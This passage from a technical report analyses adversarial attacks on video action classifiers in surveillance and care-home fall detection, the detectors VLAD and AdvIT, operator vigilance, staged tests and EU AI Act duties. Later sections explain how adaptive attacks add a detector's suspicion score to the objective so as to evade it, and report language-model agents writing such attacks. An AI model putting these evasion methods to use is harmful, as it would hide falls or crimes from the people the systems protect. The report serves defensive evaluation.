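The replacement number affects the scale of the VLAD-2 scores. With 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the scores become 1.85 for the correct label and 6.97 for the wrong one, so the operator has to set the threshold using the same number as the live system. As the number gets smaller, VLAD-2 comes closer to simply treating a label as suspicious if CLIP gives it a low score.

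### Sixteen tests against two older detectors

Mumcu and Yilmaz compared both versions with AdvIT and frame shuffling, using four attacks on each of four classifiers. Three classifiers (CSN, SlowFast and X3D) are convolutional, and the fourth, MViT, is a transformer. For each classifier, the researchers used 7,700 to 8,000 videos from Kinetics-400, setting the threshold on 80% and testing on the rest. To turn shuffling into a detector, they measured the divergence between the classifier's scores before and after shuffling.

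The table gives the average AUC over the four classifiers.

| Attack | AdvIT | Shuffling | VLAD-1 | VLAD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many gradient steps, all frames | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| One gradient step, all frames | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One altered frame | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Flickering light | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Over all 16 cases, the average AUC was 0.911 for VLAD-2, 0.736 for VLAD-1, 0.645 for shuffling and 0.552 for AdvIT. VLAD-2's lowest AUC was 0.837, while each of the other detectors fell below 0.3 in at least one case. The result for flickering light is useful because a signature check cannot detect that attack, but the researchers added the flicker digitally in this test.

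An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored clean videos as more suspicious than attacked ones. This happened with shuffling on SlowFast under the many-step attack, where the AUC was 0.211 and fell to 0.06 with a stronger perturbation. The attack gave the wrong label an average score of 0.92, and shuffling probably changed this confident output less than it changed the output for a clean video. Hwang and colleagues' own results on SlowFast were much better, but they used a perturbation limit about half as large. Shuffling also did well on MViT, where it beat VLAD-2 on three of the four attacks.

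VLAD-2's advantage is clear, but the test was easier than live use. Mumcu and Yilmaz used only videos that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, and only attacks that succeeded, so every clean label was right and every attacked one was wrong. A detector that could recognize wrong labels, but not whether an attack had caused them, would have scored perfectly. On a live stream, VLAD would also flag ordinary mistakes. At the 8.2% error rate given earlier for C3D, the classifier would mislabel about 26,600 clips a day from a camera that produces 324,000. Flagging a wrong label can be useful whatever the cause, but most of the flags would not indicate an attack.

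The AUC also doesn't show how well VLAD-2 works at low false positive rates. If the scores for clean and attacked videos followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.911 would mean that VLAD-2 catches about a third of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, which is still 324 false flags a day from that camera, it would catch about 12%. The real scores may be distributed differently.

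VLAD processed 78 frames per second on a GTX 1080 Ti, an old graphics card, and 290 on an RTX 4090. At 30 frames per second per camera, the older card could handle two cameras and the newer one nine. A site with 300 cameras, like SNCF's, would need more than 30 RTX 4090s just to run the detector.

### When CLIP is wrong

VLAD assumes that CLIP can tell which action is happening, but *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Video Action Recognition via Visual-Textual Refinement* (Yousaf and Shah, 2025) notes that adapting image models such as CLIP to actions in video remains difficult. VLAD also ignores the order of frames, because it averages CLIP's similarity scores over separate frames. A video of someone sitting down gets the same scores when played backwards, although it then shows someone standing up. Kinetics-400 hides much of this weakness, since a single frame often identifies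 the action. VLAD would probably do worse on Something-Something or Jester.

A wrong label that is close to the true one causes a similar problem. Suppose CLIP cannot distinguish falling from sitting and gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). A correct output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) has an α of 0.54. If an attack swaps the first two scores, so that the system reports sitting, α is still 0.54. Neither a threshold on α nor VLAD-2 can separate the correct output from the attacked one.

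The number of similar labels therefore affects detection. Under the two gradient attacks on MViT, VLAD-2 averaged an AUC of 0.99 in a small test with ten actions, compared with 0.89 with 400 actions. A care home system may have only a few labels, but an attacker would choose the most similar pair.

CLIP can also make mistakes without any attack. ActionCLIP, a version adapted to recognize actions, labelled 66.9% of unaltered videos correctly in Plinskiy and colleagues' tests. If its errors were unrelated to the action recognizer's, a detector that flagged every disagreement between them would flag nearly a third of the clips the recognizer had labelled correctly. VLAD avoids some of these false flags by comparing all the scores, so a clip may not be flagged when CLIP ranks another action first but still gives the reported one a fairly high score.

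Perturbations can also change CLIP's output. Attacks designed for ActionCLIP changed 72% of its correct labels. In an example from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the model LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images, correctly described a baseball player getting ready to hit the ball. After an attack that changed no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255, it described a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. Some versions of LLaVA with image encoders trained to resist attacks still described a baseball player, but one described a woman walking away from a group of motorcycles.

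A perturbation that disturbs CLIP evades VLAD only if it moves both CLIP and the classifier towards the same wrong action. If the classifier outputs walking and CLIP's scores shift towards sitting, the two still disagree. In the earlier example, CLIP scores of (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) would match the attacked output closely enough to bring α back down to 0.14. Such agreement is more likely to happen by accident if the classifier is also built on CLIP, because corrupted features would then affect both models. Using a second model with a different encoder from the classifier's makes the check more independent.

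### Newer detectors built on vision-language models

Mumcu and Yilmaz designed VLAD so that a developer could replace CLIP with another vision-language model. A model that processes the frames in order could distinguish sitting down from standing up, which CLIP's averaged scores cannot. It might also answer a direct question, such as whether the person ended up on the floor by accident. But the benefit would depend on the model's accuracy on the camera's footage, and a larger model would take longer to run. Perturbations computed on a public encoder can also work against stronger models, including the two commercial ones that Lu and colleagues attacked.

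Several newer detectors use CLIP to recognize the perturbation instead of checking the label. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares a still image with ten phrases such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". The detector learns the usual pattern of similarities from 200 clean images, then combines the ten results into one score. It does not need the classifier or its label. On average, it beat the other tested detectors on three of four image classifiers and came second on the fourth. It takes about 0.009 seconds per image, which is fast enough to check every frame from three cameras.

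This method works because perturbations made for other classifiers also shift CLIP's features. This could be a problem for VLAD, which relies on CLIP's scores staying close to normal. The size of the shift depends on the attack. A simple detector that measured only the shift had an AUC of 0.94 for a one-step attack, but 0.66 and 0.67 for two attacks that search for very small perturbations.

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) also adapts CLIP to recognize perturbations, in photos of faces. Such detectors could complement VLAD because they can work even when the wrong label fits the scene. But they may miss a backdoor that someone triggers with a body movement, since the picture contains no perturbation. VLAD might catch that attack if the false label did not fit the scene.

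Checking the label against the scene is not yet a standard part of robustness tests. The ten defences in Plinskiy and colleagues' VCR-Bench all process the video before classification, for example by compressing, blurring or shuffling it. Crude tampering could also affect the second model. *MVTamperBench*, by Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, tests video language models on footage with rotated, masked, replaced, repeated or missing frames. A model that fails on such footage would be a poor check on a camera whose connection someone is disrupting.

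### Sound and motion as further evidence

CLIP gets the same altered pixels as the classifier, but an attacker who can change only the video cannot change the sound a microphone records. Feeding both audio and video into one model does not by itself make that model safe.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tests a model that recognizes kitchen actions from still frames, motion and sound. Perturbing only one of these inputs could reduce the model's accuracy from 30.2% to 0.0%. One extreme input can outweigh the others, just as a single altered frame can outweigh the other frames.

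Their defence adds a network that compares features from the three inputs (frames, motion and sound) and estimates the probability that each has been altered, along with the probability that none has. The model also combines the features in four ways, one using all three inputs and the others each leaving out a different one. The probabilities determine how much each combination counts. If the network estimates a 0.90 probability that the frames were altered, the combination of motion and sound supplies 90% of the result. This defence improved accuracy under single-input attacks by 7.8% to 25.2% compared with earlier methods.

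The method needs at least three inputs, because with two it can detect a conflict but cannot identify which one is wrong. The inputs must also be independent. In the kitchen test, the motion input was optical flow, which software computes from the video. The researchers perturbed frames and motion separately, but on a live system, noise added to the video could affect both. Sound would then conflict with the other two inputs, and the model might discard it even though it was the only input the attacker had not altered.

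Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, detect attacks by checking how well a speaker's lip movements match the sound. They assume that noise added to the video and audio will weaken the match. The AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, and the more efficient attacks were the hardest to detect. A one-step attack with strong noise left the recognizer 10.4% accurate and was detected with an AUC of 0.99, while a multi-step attack with weaker noise left the recognizer almost completely wrong and was detected with an AUC of 0.77.

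Comparing sound with video is easier for speech because lips and sound match continuously. A fall may produce one thud, and someone who slides down a wall may make no noise at all. A microphone also gives the attacker another target. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks only the sound input of models that combine sound, video and text. In one test the attack succeeded 96.03% of the time, while the model's average confidence fell only from 0.930 to 0.850. A monitor that looked for uncertain answers would have missed most of these errors.

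### Second cameras, radio signals and wearables

Another sensor is most useful if the attacker cannot reach it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares a robot's camera images with readings from sensors in its body, which the defence treats as trusted. If the image implies one arm position and the joint sensors measure another, the defence treats the image as wrong. People filmed by a surveillance camera have no such built-in sensors, but a care home resident could wear a motion sensor that registers the impact of a fall. Radar or Wi-Fi signals can provide evidence of movement without a wearable, as in SurFi's check for replayed video.

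A second camera helps most against attacks that affect only one camera. Noise added to one feed does not change the other, and a printed texture may be outside the second camera's view. But a flickering lamp lights the scene for both cameras, and malicious software on a shared server can alter both feeds. It could also compromise data from a wearable that reports through that server.

Two cameras will also disagree without an attack. If each mislabels 8.2% of clips and their errors are independent, exactly one will be wrong on about 15% of clips. At 324,000 clips per camera per day, that is nearly 49,000 disagreements a day. Some actions are hard to recognize from any angle, so the two cameras would make some of the same mistakes and disagree less often. A detector would still need to wait for a lasting disagreement, which would delay its response to a fall.

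The system can also use the second sensor without trying to detect attacks. If it alerts staff whenever either the camera or the wearable reports a fall, an attacker has to deceive both to hide a fall. This rule produces more false alerts, since each sensor adds its own. If the system instead alerts staff only when both sensors report a fall, an attacker has to deceive both to fake a fall but only one to hide a real fall.

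## What human operators can and cannot notice

An operator who checks alerts can dismiss a false one, but an event that the software misses gives them no reason to check the camera. A lack of alerts is only weak evidence of an attack. Suppose residents of a care home fall 20 times a year and the software catches 90% of the falls, so staff receive 18 fall alerts a year, or 1.5 a month. Under an attack that hides 84% of falls, they receive about three a year. But if falls happen at random, about one month in five passes without an alert even when the software works, so a quiet month would not worry anyone. Three quiet months in a row would be suspicious, because the chance of that without an attack is about 1%. By then the attack would probably have hidden several falls.

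### Whether people see the perturbation

An operator might still notice that the picture looks wrong, but this depends heavily on the attack. In Xie and colleagues' test, students usually noticed Li and colleagues' noise. The students reported a difference in pairs with a U3D texture only slightly more often than in identical pairs, and chance could easily explain that gap.

Other studies tested whether people still understand the action. In *Bones of Contention* (2025), a study of attacks on skeleton data, researchers asked 80 people recruited online to choose the label that best described each motion, and 92.5% chose the original label for attacked motions. This suggests that such attacks can fool a classifier without turning one action into another. The naturalness test of the diffusion-based skeleton attack had left that question open. The researchers discarded answers that took less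 than eight seconds, because every motion lasted at least that long, but an operator with a queue of alerts may not look for that long.

People can also understand the action when the change is plainly visible. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) describes an attack that places a small, stylized logo in the video, usually near a corner. Participants knew which videos contained the attack and judged whether the logo affected the meaning. They thought it did in fewer than 20% of attacked videos from UCF-101 and HMDB51, and in 30% of those from Kinetics-400. The test used only 15 attacked videos, so these percentages are rough. A logo may look normal on an online video, but one that suddenly appears in a security camera feed should make an operator suspicious.

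The texture in the TARA attack is also visible, since it is a printed disc stuck to an object, but an operator who sees it may take it for an ordinary sticker. Xia and colleagues state that people in an independent human evaluation could still interpret the actions, but they do not give the number of participants or the results.

People are not good at recognizing manipulation in general. In *Video Manipulations Beyond Faces* (2022), 20 people watched each video and judged whether it had been edited to misrepresent facts. For two kinds of edit within the picture, they identified 26% and 31% of the edited videos. For one kind of edit over time, they identified 45%. A statistical comparison with their answers for real videos suggested that they could not tell edited videos from real ones. These were ordinary edits rather than adversarial noise, but the viewers had an advantage over most operators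 because they were asked to think about manipulation.

### Watching for rare events

Only someone watching the video can catch an event that the software misses, and people's attention declines during long periods of watching. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to laboratory experiments that Mackworth published in 1948. The longer people watch for brief targets, the less likely they are to detect them. One explanation is that they become less able to distinguish targets from everything else. Another is that they start to require stronger evidence before reporting a target. Rest might help with the first, and more frequent targets might help with the second, since someone who hardly ever sees a target has little reason to expect one.

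*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task, and lists camera monitoring among the jobs that require sustained vigilance. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, the medical database Medline lists 608 studies of this decline in vigilance, but only four took place in real working conditions, and none of those four involved security cameras.

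Two of the studies tested radar operators. One found a decline after 30 minutes in operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes in those looking for aircraft, but it did not report the number of participants. The other found no decline in 16 operators, but it mixed simulated data into live air traffic, which may have helped keep them alert. The laboratory results are therefore a reason for concern about camera operators, but not a reliable estimate of how many events an operator would miss after an hour.

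People can also overlook something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* examines this in people monitoring live security video. It cites earlier research which found that what people are prepared to look for most strongly influences whether they notice something unexpected. A wrong label can therefore misdirect an operator's attention as well as give an alert the wrong priority. If the software labels a collapsed person as an abandoned object, the operator may look for a bag and pay less attention to the person.

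Cameras also greatly outnumber operators. SNCF has about 20,000 cameras in its stations alone. If 50 operators worked at the same time and each switched cameras every five seconds, they would need 33 minutes to see every station camera once. Someone could fall, receive help and leave before an operator looked at the camera filming them.

Checking alerts can take up all of an operator's time. During the Cannes film festival, one municipal police officer at a time handled the alerts, in shifts of seven to nine hours. The alerts they handled averaged one every 44 seconds, day and night, for 13 days, which would have left the officer on duty little time to watch the other cameras.

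### How operators use alerts

Operators may accept an automated output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. However, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in most experiments with alarm systems, participants relied on the alarm less than they should have. As a result, participants using the alarm were often worse at distinguishing real events from harmless ones than the alarm alone.

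Ignoring the software's label is a problem when the label is more accurate than the operator. With clear video, an operator can often tell a puddle from an abandoned bag better than the software can, so ignoring the label is sensible. This habit also protects against attacks that invent events, but it doesn't help when an attack hides an event, because there is no alert to question. The danger then is that staff treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing has happened, which may be more likely if the software has been reliable.

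Staff at Willesden Green did not have to use the system. The 25 supervisors and managers who used it helped to acknowledge just over 60% of alerts overall, but only 36% of the alerts about people near the platform edge or lingering in the station. Because some supervisors responded hours or days later, TfL set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after one hour, so an alert about a person on the floor could close without anyone looking at it.

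Supervisors marked only 1% of alerts as invalid. Even if this means 1% of all the alerts they received, or about 190, that seems too few, because many of the 644 bicycle and scooter alerts were false. Some supervisors probably marked false alerts as "Valid (No Action Required)". A burst of false alerts caused by an attacker might be just as hard to see in the records.

The short human factors chapter of TfL's report recommends making the system an essential part of supervisors' equipment, possibly combining it with their other applications, and briefing staff face to face. These steps could get more alerts answered, but they would not reveal events that raised no alert.

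The Paris transport operator RATP had a more careful procedure. Operators in a separate room checked each alert before contacting the command post. If they were unsure, two people examined it together, and they could look at neighbouring cameras for another angle.

Training in the French trial was fairly brief. According to the Comité d'évaluation, it took about an hour at RATP, two hours for the Paris police, three two-hour sessions at SNCF and a day before each event in Cannes. The topics included the software, data protection and information security. The committee does not mention practice in recognizing manipulated video in its account of the training.

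### What an alert should show

To judge whether a label fits the scene, an operator needs to see the video that produced it, because the live picture may already show something else. For some alerts, TfL provided three still images taken one second apart. A 16-frame clip lasts about half a second at 30 frames per second, so at most one of those images could come from the clip that triggered the alert. Stills can show a person standing and then lying on the floor, but not necessarily whether the person fell or lay down. A replay running from a few seconds before the clip to a few seconds after it would make this easier to judge.

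The display should also show the score and the next most likely labels. If "abandoned object" scores 0.41 and "person on the ground" 0.39, the operator knows to consider both. This will not expose every attack, since some perturbations produce a wrong label with a very high score.

Marking the part of the picture that triggered the alert is more controversial. The French systems could do this only while staff were setting them up, and the operators disagreed about whether they wanted it during live use. RATP was interested, but SNCF wanted staff to analyse the picture without being influenced by the software. The Cannes police also stressed that officers should stay active in their monitoring.

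A display could meet both wishes by showing the mark only after the operator has made a first judgement. The mark would explain many ordinary errors, such as the software mistaking a reflection for a bag. It might also expose manipulation. If the software reports a fight but marks a patch of bare floor, something is wrong, even if people are moving elsewhere in the picture.

The display should also show the view from a neighbouring camera, the result of any signature check, and any disagreement between the classifier and a second model. When someone cancels an alert, the display should notify everyone who received it, which might have prevented the armed response to a student with a bag of crisps in Maryland.

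TfL's supervisors could mark an alert as valid with action required, valid without action required, or invalid. None of these options clearly covers a real event with the wrong label. An option such as "Something happened, but not this" would let supervisors record the mismatches between label and scene that an attack can produce. Several such answers from one camera in a short time would justify an inspection.

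### Reviewing footage that raised no alert

A better alert display cannot reveal events that the software missed, so someone also has to review footage it did not flag. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for checks on samples of footage, but only some of the French operators did them, and only occasionally.

SNCF compared incidents reported to its command post with the software's output and found none that the software had missed but should have detected with the cameras and settings in use. This method can find only misses that involve reported incidents. The Paris police made no such checks until the committee intervened. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering a forbidden area, and a later check confirmed that no other patrol had entered that day. This is weak evidence of reliability, because software that misses half of all intrusions would still detect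 both patrols a quarter of the time.

Random review works well for frequent events, such as fare evasion at Willesden Green, where the system sometimes reported more than 300 cases a day. But it is likely to miss rare ones. If a reviewer watches a random ten minutes of each day's footage, and a fall hidden from the system is visible for one minute, the reviewer has less than a 1% chance of seeing any of it.

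For rare events, reviewers can look for an attack's side effects instead. Checking 990 ordinary clips would probably expose Li and colleagues' class-selective perturbation. At five seconds per clip, this would take about 80 minutes, which staff could spread over several days. They would need the same camera's error rate from before the attack for comparison. They should also label each clip before seeing the software's output, or they may be inclined to agree with it.

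A detector such as VLAD can help by flagging the most suspicious clips for review. Some clips should still be picked at random, because otherwise an attacker who can evade the detector also avoids the review.

### Staging events

Having someone act out a fall in front of the camera can also show whether the software misses falls. TfL ran tests like this before it launched each type of alert and continued them afterwards. It discovered that a graphics processor had failed because planned test events did not produce alerts. The Comité d'évaluation would have liked the French operators to stage intrusions, abandoned objects and the start of a fire in the same way.

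Suppose a system normally catches 90% of staged falls, so it misses each one with a probability of 0.1. Under an attack, it misses 84%, the share of lipstick clips that C3D mislabelled under Li and colleagues' cyclic perturbation. If the falls are independent, the probability of missing three in a row is:

- without the attack: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
- with the attack: 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.59

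Three misses are therefore almost 600 times as likely with the attack as without it. But if staff investigate only after three misses, they overlook the attack 41% of the time, because a single alert is enough to reassure them. Running more tests or lowering the threshold for investigation can reduce that percentage.

| Staff investigate if the system misses | Probability without an attack | Probability with the attack |
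|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 falls | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.93 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.82 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.97 |

If staff ran one set of tests a week, the rule in the last row would lead to an unnecessary investigation about once every two years. A weaker attack is harder to detect. If it raised the share of missed falls from 10% to only 30%, the system would miss three in a row with probability 0.027.

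A failed test does not prove an attack. Suppose an attack is running during one set of tests in a thousand, and the system otherwise works normally. After three misses, the probability of an attack is about 37%. A broken processor or a camera knocked out of position could also cause three misses, and such faults are probably more common than attacks. Staff would have to repair the system whatever the cause, so the test is useful even before they know what it is.

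The calculation assumes that one fall's result does not affect the next. If the same person falls in the same place and light three times, the software may give the same result each time. In the extreme case, three misses are no stronger evidence than one, because the probabilities of three misses are 0.1 and 0.84 instead of 0.001 and 0.59. Tests should therefore use different people, places and times of day. The 90% also has to come from staged falls on the same camera, and an actor who drops onto a mat may be easier to recognize than a resident who slides down a wall. The 84% comes from clips of people applying lipstick, not from falls or complete alarm systems.

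The attack must also be running during the test and affect the staged action. A continuous perturbation that hides falls meets these conditions, as does a replay that runs all day, since the staged fall would not appear in the picture. Several other attacks could escape:

- A flickering light or network disruption that the attacker uses only during a crime. If it lasts one hour a week, a test at a random time has about a 1 in 168 chance of coinciding with it.
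- A backdoor with a trigger that the actor does not perform, or a printed texture that only the attacker carries.
- A perturbation that hides robberies, if staff stage only falls.
- An attack that invents events without hiding any.
- An attack by an insider who knows the test schedule and switches it off in time.

Staff can reduce the last risk by choosing test times at random and telling few people in advance.

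Inserting recorded events into the video is cheaper than staging them. Researchers have similarly added simulated threats to the images that baggage screeners checked. Inserted events can show whether operators are paying attention, and regular tests may help them stay alert. But an event inserted at the server cannot reveal a blocked camera or a replay that begins between the camera and the server. Staging a fall in front of the camera tests the whole system, from the picture to the response.

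### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight and for resistance to attacks, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rules as amended in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
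- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

An operator who sees only alerts cannot detect missed events, so random reviews or staged tests would be an obvious way to meet the first requirement. Article 14 does not prescribe either, and it does not specify what an alert must display. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the law. The experiments with alarms suggest that training should also cover the opposite error, ignoring a system that is right.

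Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The version adopted in 2024 names manipulated training data and adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum attack success rate. The AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define the three terms.

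Many of the security systems described here probably fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list police systems that would not generally be high-risk, including software that detects weapons or suspicious parcels, and software that detects unusual movements such as running, raised arms or a fighting stance, as long as it does not identify the person. Much of the French trial fits that description, and the London trial took place outside the EU.

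A similar system can be high-risk if it has a different purpose. Software that infers emotions from posture or movement counts as emotion recognition, which is high-risk where the Act does not prohibit it. A product that claims to detect anger could therefore face stricter rules than one that detects a fighting stance. Software that identifies people by comparing their walk with a database is also high-risk. Other high-risk uses include managing workers, detecting prohibited behaviour by students and setting priorities for emergency services. The provider cannot avoid the classification just by having a person check the output.

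A care-home fall detector that only alerts the home's own staff does not clearly match any of these uses. It could still be high-risk as a product, or as a safety component of one, if certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess it. This might apply to a fall detector sold as a medical device. When a system identifies someone remotely, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. It does not require this for fall or fight alerts.

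The guidelines are not binding. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers and users of AI systems, including those outside the high-risk class, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. These could include teaching operators that an attack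 may produce no alert, but a buyer who wants staged tests or a particular alert display would currently have to put them in the contract.

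## How detectors and defences hold up against attackers who know them

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who obtains a copy of the product can study its detector and classifier and design an adaptive attack that fools both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that researchers who propose a defence should always attempt such an attack on it after settling every detail.

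A detector measures a side effect of an attack, such as labels that flicker between neighbouring frames. Older attacks have that side effect because their designers had no reason to avoid it, so a high detection rate on them does not show whether an attacker could remove the side effect and still change the label.

### Adding the detector to the attack

An ordinary attack searches for the perturbation p that makes the classifier's loss J as large as possible. If S is the detector's suspicion score, an adaptive attack searches for the p that maximizes

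J(x + p) − λ × S(x + p)

while changing no pixel value by more than ε. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. Zhou and colleagues use this objective, with λ = 1, to attack their own detector, USAD.

Suppose a detector flags clips with S above 0.5, and the search can reach three perturbations. The last three columns give the attacker's objective for different values of λ.

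| Perturbation | J | Correct label's score | S | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | −15.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.7 |

With λ = 0, the attack selects A, and the detector flags it. With λ = 2, it selects B, which probably changes the label and stays below the threshold. With λ = 20, it selects C, which evades the detector but leaves the label correct. A researcher who tried only λ = 20 would wrongly conclude that no attack could change the label without being flagged.

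Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reduced this problem by penalizing the suspicion score only when it is above the detection threshold. In this example, the penalty would be max(S − 0.5, 0). Once the score falls below the threshold, the search can concentrate on fooling the classifier.

The same method applies to VLAD, the detector that compares a classifier's scores with CLIP's. CLIP is public, so an attacker can compute how each pixel affects its scores. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that VLAD is robust to varying attack methods and strengths, but this does not establish that it is robust to an attack that includes VLAD's score in its objective.

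### The record with images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors for still images and evaded all of them. One detector, a neural network trained to distinguish normal handwritten digits from adversarial ones, was 98% accurate when the attacker ignored it. An attack that targeted the classifier and detector together succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose outputs varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because its objective gave the search a poor gradient to follow, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their new objective required the same wrong label from many random versions of the classifier, and 98% of the altered images then evaded the detector. On small colour photos, the changes had to be about five times as large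 as without the detector, but people still could not see them.

Keeping the detector's details secret gave little protection. In a test on images of digits, Carlini and Wagner attacked a copy of the system that they had trained on different data. The altered images fooled the original system 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 15% larger.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke or substantially weakened every one. Many of the original tests had been too weak. One defence, a group of networks that vote, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the size of each attack step lowered this to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different method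 lowered it to 0%.

Another of the thirteen defences resembles the checks that compare a video model's outputs over time. It detects manipulated speech by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tested it with an adaptive attack that sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. This was a sign that the attack was flawed, because an attacker with no limit can replace the recording entirely. Tramèr and colleagues made the full recording produce a chosen sentence and the first part produce the beginning of that sentence. This fooled both the recognizer and the detector every time. The median size of the largest change rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 steps.

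Researchers have automated part of the work of designing such attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had thought it could not be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language models the papers and code for real defences and asked them to write the attacks. The best agent succeeded against 21% of the defences. Language models have improved a great deal since March 2025, so an attacker today probably needs less expertise.

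### What AdvIT's adaptive test covered

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT, which compares a frame with a prediction made from earlier frames, against adaptive attacks. They report that its detection rate "stays almost the same" when the attacker has access to the detector, and that perturbations designed for one optical flow estimator rarely worked on another.

In the test, the attacker tries to make the model give the same wrong output for the real and predicted frames, which would remove the inconsistency that AdvIT detects. AdvIT adds random error to the optical flow, so the attack averages over 30 random samples at each step. The attacker can also compute gradients through the flow-estimation network, so this is a serious test of whether randomness alone protects the detector.

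But in Xiao and colleagues' objective, the attacker alters only the current frame. The software builds each predicted frame from the pixels of an earlier, unaltered frame, so the attacker can influence the prediction only by disturbing the estimated motion. Someone with access to the video feed could alter the earlier frames as well. The objective also sets a separate target for each frame, which is better suited to a model that outlines objects than to one that labels a whole clip.

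The adaptive test did not reveal AdvIT's main weakness. An attack designed with knowledge of AdvIT failed, but the U3D textures brought the detector's AUC close to chance, even though Xie and colleagues did not include AdvIT's score in their search for the textures.

Attackers could also target the flow estimator. *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan et al., 2019) describes patterns that disturb the estimated motion far beyond the area they cover, and in many cases erase an object's motion completely. Networks with an encoder-decoder design, such as the FlowNet used in AdvIT's adaptive test, were very sensitive to these patterns. If an attacker erased the motion, the predicted frame would nearly copy the earlier one, and noise fixed on the screen would stay almost in place.

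### VCR-Bench

Defences for video are hard to compare because researchers use different clips, perturbation limits and attacks. VCR-Bench, by Plinskiy and colleagues, puts 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences into one framework. The published results cover 19 of the classifiers, seven attacks and six defences. The tests used 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for white-box attacks.

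The table gives averages over the attacks for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

UniFormerV2 is the most accurate of the 19 models on unaltered videos, but TSM, a much less accurate model, does slightly better under attack. Attacks succeeded least often against TAdaFormer, and those that did succeed needed larger changes to the video. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that the way a model combines evidence from different frames matters more than its size or its accuracy on normal videos. With only 100 videos, chance could shift a success rate by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar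 rates is uncertain.

TAdaFormer's 49.50% is an average that includes weak attacks, so it overstates how often the model would withstand a real attacker, who would choose a strong attack and could try several on each video. If two attacks each fool a model on half the videos, but on different halves, an attacker who tries both succeeds on every video. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends counting a video as safe only if the model withstands every attack on it.

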